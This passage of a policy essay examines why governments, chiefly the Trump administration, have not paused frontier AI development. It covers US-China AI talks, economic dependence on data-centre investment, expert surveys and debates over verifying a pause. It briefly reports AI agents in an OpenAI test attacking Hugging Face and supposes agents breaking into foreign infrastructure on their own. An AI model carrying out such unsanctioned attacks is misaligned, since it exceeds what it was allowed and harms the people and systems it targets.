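A leader who refuses a pause only because China would carry on should want to find out whether China would stop. The two governments have had several chances to discuss this. Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). Bessent said that month that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Chinese commentators argued the opposite, that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage (Asia Times, 2026).

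Chinese and US officials held a first dialogue on AI, as part of trade negotiations, before Xi visited Washington in late September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two presidents agreed there to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another exchange in November. They did not reach a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

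An incident channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure on their own, Washington could tell Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that the channel's success will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Even if it works, the channel would not slow development in either country.

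Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the reported results limits what models either country may train. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

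China says it and the United States should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In July Xi also called for shared rules and technical standards. These proposals do not include a pause, and the foreign ministry's warning about fear-mongering suggests China has little interest in one. China also objects to American chip controls and has threatened to retaliate against the November rules. Its leaders could see a pause that left those controls in place as a way to preserve the American lead.

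On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The fear of pausing while China continues does not explain this well, since global rules would apply to China too. Trump may expect China to break them, or he may prefer a race he thinks the United States is winning.

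Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither government is reported to have proposed a mutual pause at any of these meetings, so the claim that China would refuse one has not been tested.

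## The view that governments depend on AI investment for growth

When Trump rejected global AI rules in Shenzhen, he may have been more worried about the economy than about China. According to WPXI, he sees the industry as driving the American stock market. A leader who thinks growth, share prices and pensions depend on AI investment has reason to refuse a pause, even if no company lobbies against one and no other country is racing to develop AI.

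Political scientists call this the structural power of business, meaning the influence firms have because governments depend on their investment. The idea owes much to "The Market as Prison", a 1982 article by Charles Lindblom of Yale University. As Farrelly (2007) explains in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, nobody can compel firms to invest or hire, so governments have to induce them. If a reform lowers expected profits, firms invest less for ordinary commercial reasons, and people lose their jobs. Lindblom called this punishment automatic because nobody has to organise it. Politicians learn to expect it, so they never propose many of the reforms voters might like.

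If governments depend on AI investment for growth, AI companies have almost no need to lobby. Ministers listen to business because high unemployment brings governments down, according to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*.

But rich countries have passed many laws that employers said would ruin them, so the power that investment gives business over governments must vary. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that this power is strongest when firms can easily leave. American employers had great influence over welfare policy while the states made most of it, because firms could move to another state. They lost much of that influence in the 1930s, when the federal government took over. Newsom's veto of California's AI safety bill fits this account, since he began his argument by citing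 the number of AI companies in his state.

A national pause would leave companies fewer places to go, especially while Washington controls exports of the chips they need. But they could still hurt the economy without moving if they stopped building.

### Data centres and GDP

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. The 2026 plans equal about 2.3% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026) puts the AI industry as a whole at about 3.6% of the economy and its 2026 investment at almost $1 trillion.

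These figures overstate what the American economy would lose if the spending stopped. The four companies also build abroad, and much of what they install at home comes from Asian factories. GDP counts only what a country produces itself:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

where C is household consumption, I investment, G government spending on goods and services, X exports and M imports. If a company installs $1 million of imported servers in Virginia, I and M both rise by $1 million, and GDP does not change. Only the domestic part of the project adds to GDP, such as construction work and American-made equipment.

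Growth also depends on how much spending rises, not on its level. The four companies planned to spend $315 billion more than in 2025, or about 1% of GDP. If they spend three-quarters of the increase in the United States, and half of that on imports, they would add about $118 billion to GDP (315 × 0.75 × 0.5), or just under 0.4%. Both shares are assumptions, but published estimates also fall sharply once economists subtract imports.

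Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, produced the best-known high estimate of AI investment's contribution to growth, and Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, produced one of the lowest. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports a forecast by Oxford Economics and a calculation by the Russian analysts Euler. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) uses the second official estimate for the third quarter.

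| Source | Period | What the estimate covers | Contribution to US growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Investment in information-processing equipment and software, before subtracting imports | 92% of all growth |
| Hatzius | 2025 | AI investment after subtracting imports | Close to zero |
| Oxford Economics (from Kommersant) | Forecast for 2026 | Large-scale AI investment by US companies | Plus 0.4 percentage points |
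| Euler (from Kommersant) | Third quarter of 2026 | Imports of AI equipment alone | Minus 1.5 percentage points |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Investment in computers and software, less imports of computers and chips | Close to zero |

Kommersant is wrong to conclude from Euler's figure that AI investment is holding growth back. When statisticians calculate GDP, they subtract imported equipment only to cancel what they have already counted as investment or inventory, so GDP would have been about the same without the imports.

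Furman and Hatzius disagree less than it appears from their numbers. Furman measured how much of recorded growth came from one kind of spending, while Hatzius measured how much of that spending went to domestic production. Hatzius's approach is better for judging how much a government would lose from a pause. Econbrowser's calculation is probably a little too low for this, since it leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic work.

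Other parts of the economy would also make up some of the loss. In The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, the economist Dean Baker argues that data centres are taking builders and computer chips away from other projects. Computer prices fell for decades but rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. If AI companies stopped building data centres, homebuilders could hire some of the workers.

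But politicians mostly see the headline figures. On 29 October, five days before the midterms, the Commerce Department announced growth of 3.4%, with investment in computers and related equipment up 37.4%. Trump told reporters that the country was "doing unbelievably well" (Rainey, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, 2026). The department later raised the growth estimate to 4.3% (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). A president who believes that AI produced this growth will protect AI, whatever economists say about imports.

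### Share prices and household wealth

Politicians get an earlier warning from share prices than from GDP. On 5 November, two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell 6.4% and lost about $2.3 trillion in value, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. In its headline, NPR attributed the fall to fears of an AI crackdown (Nam (2026), *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*).

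Voters chose candidates who wanted limits, investors sold shares to protect themselves, and President Trump told voters "you only have yourselves to blame" (Rahman (2026), *How much big tech firms that signed Trump AI deal lost*). This sequence, which required no lobbying, is close to what Lindblom described. Trump also told Americans that the election had shrunk their 401(k)s, the retirement accounts that many employers offer (Mollman (2026), *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers*).

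The election explains only part of the fall in AI shares, and its timing matches the fall less closely than Trump suggested. The day after the election, when investors knew that Democrats had done well, the Dow Jones index rose 3%. AI shares had already started falling in early October. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the later falls to debt, new tariffs and inflation as well as expected regulation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal that month, and when the company reinstated him its shares rose 31.5% in a day.

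By late November, the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion in six weeks (The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026)). Economists estimate the effect of such losses on household spending with

change in yearly spending = m × change in wealth

where m is how much of each extra dollar of wealth people spend in a year. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Plamen Nenov and Alp Simsek (2021) put m at about 3 cents for American shares. A lasting loss of $4 trillion would therefore reduce spending by about $120 billion a year, or nearly 0.4% of GDP. The true figure is lower because foreigners own some of the shares.

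A pause could hurt the economy more through the stock market than through cancelled building work. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, calculated in October 2025 that a fall on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households over $20 trillion. If households cut their annual spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $600 billion less a year, almost 2% of GDP. Baker thinks consumption already depends on the boom, because consumption grew much faster than wages in the third quarter and richer households were probably spending their stock market gains.

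### Taxes and official forecasts

Governments also need growth to pay for their borrowing. If official forecasters counted on AI to make workers much more productive, a pause would immediately reduce expected tax revenue, and a finance minister would have to raise taxes or cut spending.

Forecasters, however, have been cautious about AI's effect on growth. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, assumed that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, making the economy about 1% larger after ten years. Federal taxes take about 17% of GDP, so making today's economy 1% larger would raise about $55 billion more a year, compared with a deficit of nearly $2 trillion.

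On that assumption, a six-month delay would cost the economy about 0.05% of GDP. This estimate may be too high, since businesses could keep using existing models during a pause on training new ones. A permanent ban on superintelligence might forgo far larger gains, but the office's forecast does not include them, so forgoing them would not create a budget shortfall.

Small changes in productivity growth matter in Britain, where the government has little room in its budget. In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility cut its forecast of yearly productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, for reasons that had little to do with an AI pause. This lowered expected tax revenue in 2029–30 by about £16 billion. At that rate, losing 0.1 points of growth from AI would cost about £5 billion in revenue.

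California's Legislative Analyst's Office warned in November 2025 that enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices and, because the state taxes gains on shares, its income tax revenue too. It added that the gains might not last. A governor there could have less tax revenue within a year of an AI slump, long before any effect on productivity.

### Growth strategies

Governments have written their hopes for AI investment into official policy. The US action plan of July 2025 promised faster permits for data centres and told federal agencies to avoid funding AI projects in states with burdensome AI rules. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) quotes the White House as wanting the private sector "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argue that the plan also protects companies from a fall in private demand by giving them long-term government contracts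 (Common Dreams' *Ocasio-Cortez Says ‘We Should Not Be Entertaining a Bailout’ of AI Industry*).

In Britain, the investor Matt Clifford wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the government endorsed in January 2025. The plan created "AI growth zones", where data centres get planning permission and electricity connections sooner. Ministers said AI could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, worth an average of £47 billion annually over a decade. The 1.5-point figure is 15 times the yearly gain the Congressional Budget Office assumes for the United States. Politicians who believe such estimates will expect a pause to cost far more than forecasters do.

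Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to put binding rules on the few companies that make the most powerful AI models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly because they worried it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, put it off for at least another year so that it could also deal with copyright. It had still not appeared by the autumn of 2026. Ministers also delayed the bill because they wanted to stay on good terms with the Trump administration.

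The European Union passed the AI Act and then softened it. In February 2025 von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a programme to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large data centres. In 2026 the Union adopted the "Omnibus", a set of changes to the Act that delays the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. But the Omnibus did not abolish the duties on developers of the largest models, so the companies that a pause would affect gained less than firms that sell or use AI for hiring or medicine.

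Some governments outside the West have invested directly in AI companies. MGX, an investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and helped to launch Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for American data centres. The United Arab Emirates wants AI to replace some of its income from oil. Its rulers don't face elections, but they would lose money if the companies stopped developing new models. If the United States imposed a pause, an American company could also move its work to the UAE's data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, provided Washington allowed the chip exports.

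### Rules that investors can live with

If governments are protecting investment, we would expect them to oppose measures that stop it but tolerate other rules. Consistent with this, most lawmakers of both parties in Washington rejected a March 2026 proposal by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt new data centres until national safeguards were in place. The industry's trade group predicted the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and billions in local taxes (Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026)).

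The bank UBS made a similar distinction after the midterms. It told clients that regulation would probably spread AI investment over a longer period and into different places "rather than derailing it", according to Financial Express' *AI stocks under pressure after US midterms*. If UBS is right, a government could pass fairly strict rules and keep most of the investment.

Dependence on AI investment does not easily explain why some governments lack even modest rules. Safety tests and incident reports would add little to the budgets of companies that each spend over $100 billion a year on data centres, and the European Union's duties for large models have not driven those companies out of its market. Yet the United States has no such duties at federal level, and Britain has not published its bill. Perhaps politicians overestimate what rules would cost, or fear that a first rule would make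 investors expect a harsher one. If neither is true, something besides dependence on investment must be stopping them from regulating.

A pause on training also need not halt data centre construction, since companies could keep building to run existing models for more customers. But Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its computing in 2024 for research and training, and investors have paid for future models as well as current ones. A short pause would probably disrupt their plans much less than a permanent ban.

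Texas is a difficult case for this view. Wells Fargo estimates that the state has 27% of the country's planned data centre capacity, so if the view were right, its governor would have been among the last to threaten the industry. Yet Abbott and the Democrat who beat him both promised a halt, evidently because they thought opposing data centres would win more votes than defending them.

The view also explains recent years better than it explains 2023. The same four companies invested about $150 billion that year, a fifth of what they planned for 2026, and much of it had nothing to do with AI. The economy depended far less on their investment then, but governments were no more willing to impose a pause. Governments may have been protecting growth they hoped for, as Britain did with its growth zones. But almost any promising technology offers that hope, and governments have restricted some of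 those technologies anyway.

### If the boom is a bubble

A government that depends on AI investment has to worry about whether that investment will last. The European Central Bank has warned that the industry's debts are opaque and that its companies are tied together by shared ownership and promises to buy from one another. In late November, investors demanded a yield of almost 18% on 2031 bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. A yield that high means investors saw a serious risk that the company would not repay them.

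Slowing the AI investment boom before it gets bigger could be sensible, since a smaller boom would do less damage when it ended. A pause could therefore seem prudent even to people who don't care about superintelligence. But a pause might also start a crash, and voters would blame the politicians who ordered it. If politicians wait and a crash comes anyway, they can blame the companies.

So far, Democrats have concentrated on who would pay if AI companies failed. On 29 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters and 11 colleagues introduced a resolution urging the government not to rescue insolvent AI companies. It would rule out emergency loans, injections of public money and large payoffs for departing executives, and would instead direct help to workers and retired people. The resolution compares the boom to the housing bubble before 2008 and says borrowing for data centres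 is several times projected revenue (Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*). Senator Adam Schiff planned a similar measure for the Senate.

The resolution is not binding, and Congress has changed its mind about bailouts before. On 29 September 2008, the House rejected a $700 billion rescue of the banks, and the Dow fell 7% that day. The House passed a revised version four days later. The market's reaction led members who had voted against the rescue to support it, as Lindblom would have expected. Congress may find it easier to let AI companies fail than banks, because people don't keep their savings in them and their customers could switch to a cheaper chatbot. It may be harder to let the AI companies' lenders fail.

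No one had formally proposed a rescue to Congress when the resolution appeared, and HR NEWS calls the bailout "a warning, not a proposal". But Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive has offered the government a 5% stake in the company and that the administration considered it. A government that owned part of OpenAI would reduce the value of its shares by ordering a pause, and would find it harder to let the company fail.

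Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* that a disguised rescue of the AI industry has already begun. Their evidence is that in November, while AI shares were falling, the Senate approved a bill that would make it easier to build data centres and their power supply, and the White House pushed to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. The bill contains no money for failing AI companies, and its supporters also want cheaper energy. Still, the administration responded to the fall in AI shares by offering the industry help, which is more consistent with dependence on AI investment than with caution.

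Casar sponsors both the no-bailout resolution and the House bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and the two measures support each other. Investors who don't expect a bailout will probably lend less, and a smaller boom would make a pause less costly. A crash would also wipe out much of the wealth that a pause now threatens, although a government in a recession might be desperate for any investment.

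### Lobbying, China or growth

Lobbying and structural power usually push governments in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate. A rare chance to do so came in September 2026, when Amodei and Altman called for slower development and Trump refused. If governments simply did what companies asked, the request should have helped. Worry about investors could explain the refusal, because a chief executive who asks for a slowdown does not stop shareholders from selling. But the industry was also divided, with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg doubting that it needed to slow down, so Trump may have been listening to other executives.

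Officials' personal financial interests are another possible explanation. The House resolution claims that the White House's AI adviser was invested in at least 449 companies with ties to AI while he pushed to remove obstacles for the industry. An official with such investments might oppose a pause even if it would do little harm to the economy.

The China argument is harder to separate from the growth argument, because politicians use both at once. When the industry's trade group warned about jobs in March, Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, rejected the same moratorium because he refused to "hand the lead in AI to China". If China offered to stop at the same time, with inspections, politicians' responses would show which concern mattered to them. Someone who feared only China should want to accept, but someone who feared a stock market crash would still refuse, since a pause in both countries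 would hurt American shares too. After the November sell-off, Trump promised to work with states that wanted to become "RICH" from AI, which suggests that he might be hard to persuade, since states could want that just as much if China had stopped.

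## The view that decision-makers doubt the danger or the remedy

Even a leader with no worries about China or the stock market might refuse a pause, either because they doubt that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or because they doubt that a pause would prevent one. People often run these two doubts together, but a simple calculation separates them. A pause is worth ordering if

p × r × H > C

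where p is the chance of a catastrophe without a pause, r the share of that chance that a pause would remove, H the harm a catastrophe would do, and C the cost of pausing. Suppose one official puts p at 20% and r at 1%, and another puts p at 1% and r at 20%. Both think a pause would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, so both may oppose it. An alarming accident would do most to change the mind of the official who doubts the danger. A reliable way to inspect data centres would do most to persuade the one who doubts the pause.

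### The case that AI is a normal technology

The best-known case for doubting the danger is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but gradually.

Narayanan's slides for a talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into stages. Researchers develop a method, such as large language models, and companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Some individuals then use the product to make simple apps. People and organisations adapt to what it can do only later. Models can improve quickly in tests while these later stages stay slow, because hospitals and banks still have to retrain staff and satisfy regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, which would give institutions time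 to respond.

They also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. They accept that accidents and misuse will happen, and their essay recommends addressing catastrophic risks mainly through resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks. They fear that restricting who can build powerful models would make society more fragile, because everyone would then depend on a few companies.

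An official who accepts this argument has good reason to refuse a pause, but not to refuse all rules. A review in the online law journal Jotwell points out that the argument does not apply to laws against AI's present harms, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

The argument is weakest inside the AI companies, which can use a new model without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, claims that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation. The agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were part of an OpenAI test, not a product on sale. But Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so Narayanan and Kapoor could see the attack as an ordinary accident with a new technology. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*,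 attributes their essay's popularity mainly to people wanting it to be true, but that would not make the essay wrong.

### Officials who dismiss the danger

President Trump has gone much further in public than Narayanan and Kapoor. On 14 September 2026 he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of an AI takeover to warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). When reporters asked Vice President JD Vance about AI the same day, he said Americans should not be "scared of anything" (The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a 'hoax'*).

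The administration has sometimes acted as if AI were dangerous. CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that it temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models and that the Pentagon tried to label the company's models a security risk. Those steps may have had more to do with the administration's poor relations with Anthropic than with safety. Trump called AI a "Golden Goose" in a September post, and he may doubt the danger partly because believing in it would mean giving up something he values.

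Other governments have agreed to a similar approach on paper. In August all G20 countries, including China and Russia, accepted the nonbinding "Carolina Principles", according to Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), a commentary on a conservative site. Under these principles, governments should avoid creating new AI regulators and make new rules only for demonstrated new kinds of harm. A pause could hardly meet that standard, since it is meant to prevent harm that has not happened yet. But a government might accept nonbinding principles to please Washington, whatever it believes about AI.

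### Surveys of experts and officials

Surveys don't show that experts mostly doubt the danger. If they did, politicians could reasonably side with the experts against the public. Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity.

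Experts expect more good from AI than the public does. In 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 56% of the experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would do too little in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

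*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults, which asked about bans only on AI that can feel and perceive. Two-thirds of the researchers opposed a government ban, while the public was divided, with 41% against and 31% in favour. Immediate regulation had more support among the public (66%) than among researchers (41%). The researchers may object to bans on AI in general, or they may have thought that feelings were a poor reason for one.

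None of these surveys was designed to sample people who could vote for a pause. Hatz and colleagues surveyed American local officials in 2022 and 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of artificial intelligence*. Most officials supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. Support for regulation among Republican officials rose to a majority between the two years. But local officials have no power over frontier training runs. Members of Congress do hear far more from AI companies, so their views may differ from those of local officials.

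### Whether politicians misjudge their voters

Politicians might also refuse a pause because they don't realise how many voters want one. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 American state politicians to estimate their constituents' views on nine issues. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, Republicans most of all. One likely reason is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact their legislators. Pilet and colleagues (2023) found the same conservative bias among politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland.

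AI was not among the nine issues, and because many Republican voters support a pause, it is unclear which direction the bias would take on that question. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira (2024) found that unelected insiders, such as lobbyists and civil servants, tend to assume the public agrees with them. If that also holds for AI, officials who doubt the danger will think most voters doubt it too.

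Trump seems to have noticed the public's anger but doubted that it was real. In September he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that only China was happy about it. The midterms then gave him much better information about what voters thought of data centres, and he did not change his position, so misjudging voters was probably not the main obstacle in his case.

### Doubts about whether a pause would work

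Amodei has long taken the danger seriously, but he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would have had no good use for the extra time. The models of that period could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from current models.

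People who think a pause would buy useful time may still doubt that anyone could verify it. Even one company's delay is hard to check. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). An engineer's blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The engineer accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had already disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. But investors can't use a prospectus to check what the company's computers are doing.

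Amodei responds to this objection by proposing that outside evaluators get the same access as employees, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Advocates of a pause could use the same method, along with the chip inspections that Shavit proposed for international agreements. The objection is weak against a domestic pause, because the US government could send inspectors to a few companies without trusting any foreign power, but it is much stronger against a pause that depends on China.

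A compute threshold would also be hard to enforce for long. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, training a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 5.5 × 10²² in five years. A hundred of the H200 chips that Nvidia sought to sell to China could perform that many in about 16 days, at 40% of their top speed. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but would eventually have to watch thousands of small groups of chips.

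Advocates can reply that this projection assumes research continues at full speed during the pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) also traces most past gains to changes that help mainly at large scale, and concludes that small models have improved much more slowly than researchers had assumed. If so, it would be a long time before a hundred chips were enough. Amodei would avoid the problem by tying the rules to what a model can do. Under the checkpoints described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a model that reached a set level of capability could advance only with evidence that it was safe. But developers would have to agree on how to measure both capability and safety.

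A pause could also make progress faster once it ended. Suppose the computing power used in the largest training runs quadruples every year because companies keep buying chips. If a two-year pause stopped training but not the purchases, the first run afterwards could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Society would have to deal all at once with changes that would otherwise have come gradually.

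Some of the best evidence for this objection comes from people who want a pause. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how long various measures would delay advanced AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. In these projections, developers have to wait before using any new frontier model to improve later ones.

| Measure | What it would delay | Median delay |
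|---|---|---|
| Starting one training run six weeks late, while other research continues | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| A 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| A 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

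The six-week delay gains so little because researchers keep working in the meantime. The estimates are very uncertain, and the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect of that delay. It answers the objection by proposing to pause the research too, or at least cap the computing power companies may use for it. Governments could then raise the cap gradually to avoid a jump when the pause ends. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips they could not use, but that would bring back the economic costs politicians fear.

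Lifland and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks the right choices could make the risks very small and hopes to gain a year or two. Lifland thinks the research would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

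### When the companies asked for help

The companies' public position changed in 2026. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace "automated AI development", but did not yet ask for a slower pace.

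Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. So the letter does not show what most employees think, although many of the most senior ones signed. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's 2025 AI action plan and now works at OpenAI, signed but said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary.

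The next day, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He also said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. When Amodei called for an immediate slowdown on 12 September, Altman agreed within hours (Berkowitz, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, 2026). Altman rejected the race argument, adding that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed Amodei.

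Much of the resistance came from people who doubted the companies' motives. Vance said the companies' request for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the large laboratories "a cartel by any other name" because they wanted exemptions from competition law. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had suggested a few days earlier that AI laboratories emphasised security problems in order to sell security products. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China.

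Most officials can't check a claim about AI risk for themselves, so they judge it partly by who makes it. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay, and rules that large companies can afford might keep out smaller ones. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "bankruptcy" (Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*). A company's interests don't determine whether its warning is true, and many researchers with nothing to sell have given the same warning.

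The refusal suggests that Trump's doubt mattered more than the industry's. Amodei had once seen little point in a slowdown but came to demand one, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him, yet Washington produced only a voluntary accord. Even so, a president who believed the warnings might not order a pause. President Biden took the danger seriously enough to sign an executive order in 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but he did not stop them from training new ones. Burnham shares Biden's concern and has not stopped developers in Britain either.

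Amodei opposes a pause, so what Trump refused was also much milder than one. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei objects that a pause could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay its benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said companies need not wait for them.

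People who want governments to order a halt consider these offers far too small. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one is like slowing to 85 km/h.

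Trump can veto a pause until his term ends in January 2029, and Congress could override him only with a two-thirds vote in each house. Supporters would have to win those votes while the best-known advocate of slower development tells legislators that a pause is a bad idea.

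## The view that no crisis has forced a decision

On this view, governments have not paused AI because no disaster has yet made continuing development riskier for politicians than stopping it. Governments often leave a known danger alone until it hurts people, and then legislate in a hurry. A large enough disaster might change Trump's mind about a pause, or give Congress the votes to override his veto.

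### Which disasters change policy

In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful and visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984, and Thomas Birkland narrowed it in *After Disaster* (1997) by comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Under Birkland's definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), the event must be sudden and fairly rare, and it must do harm, or show that harm is possible, to a particular place or group. The public and policymakers must also learn of it at almost the same time.

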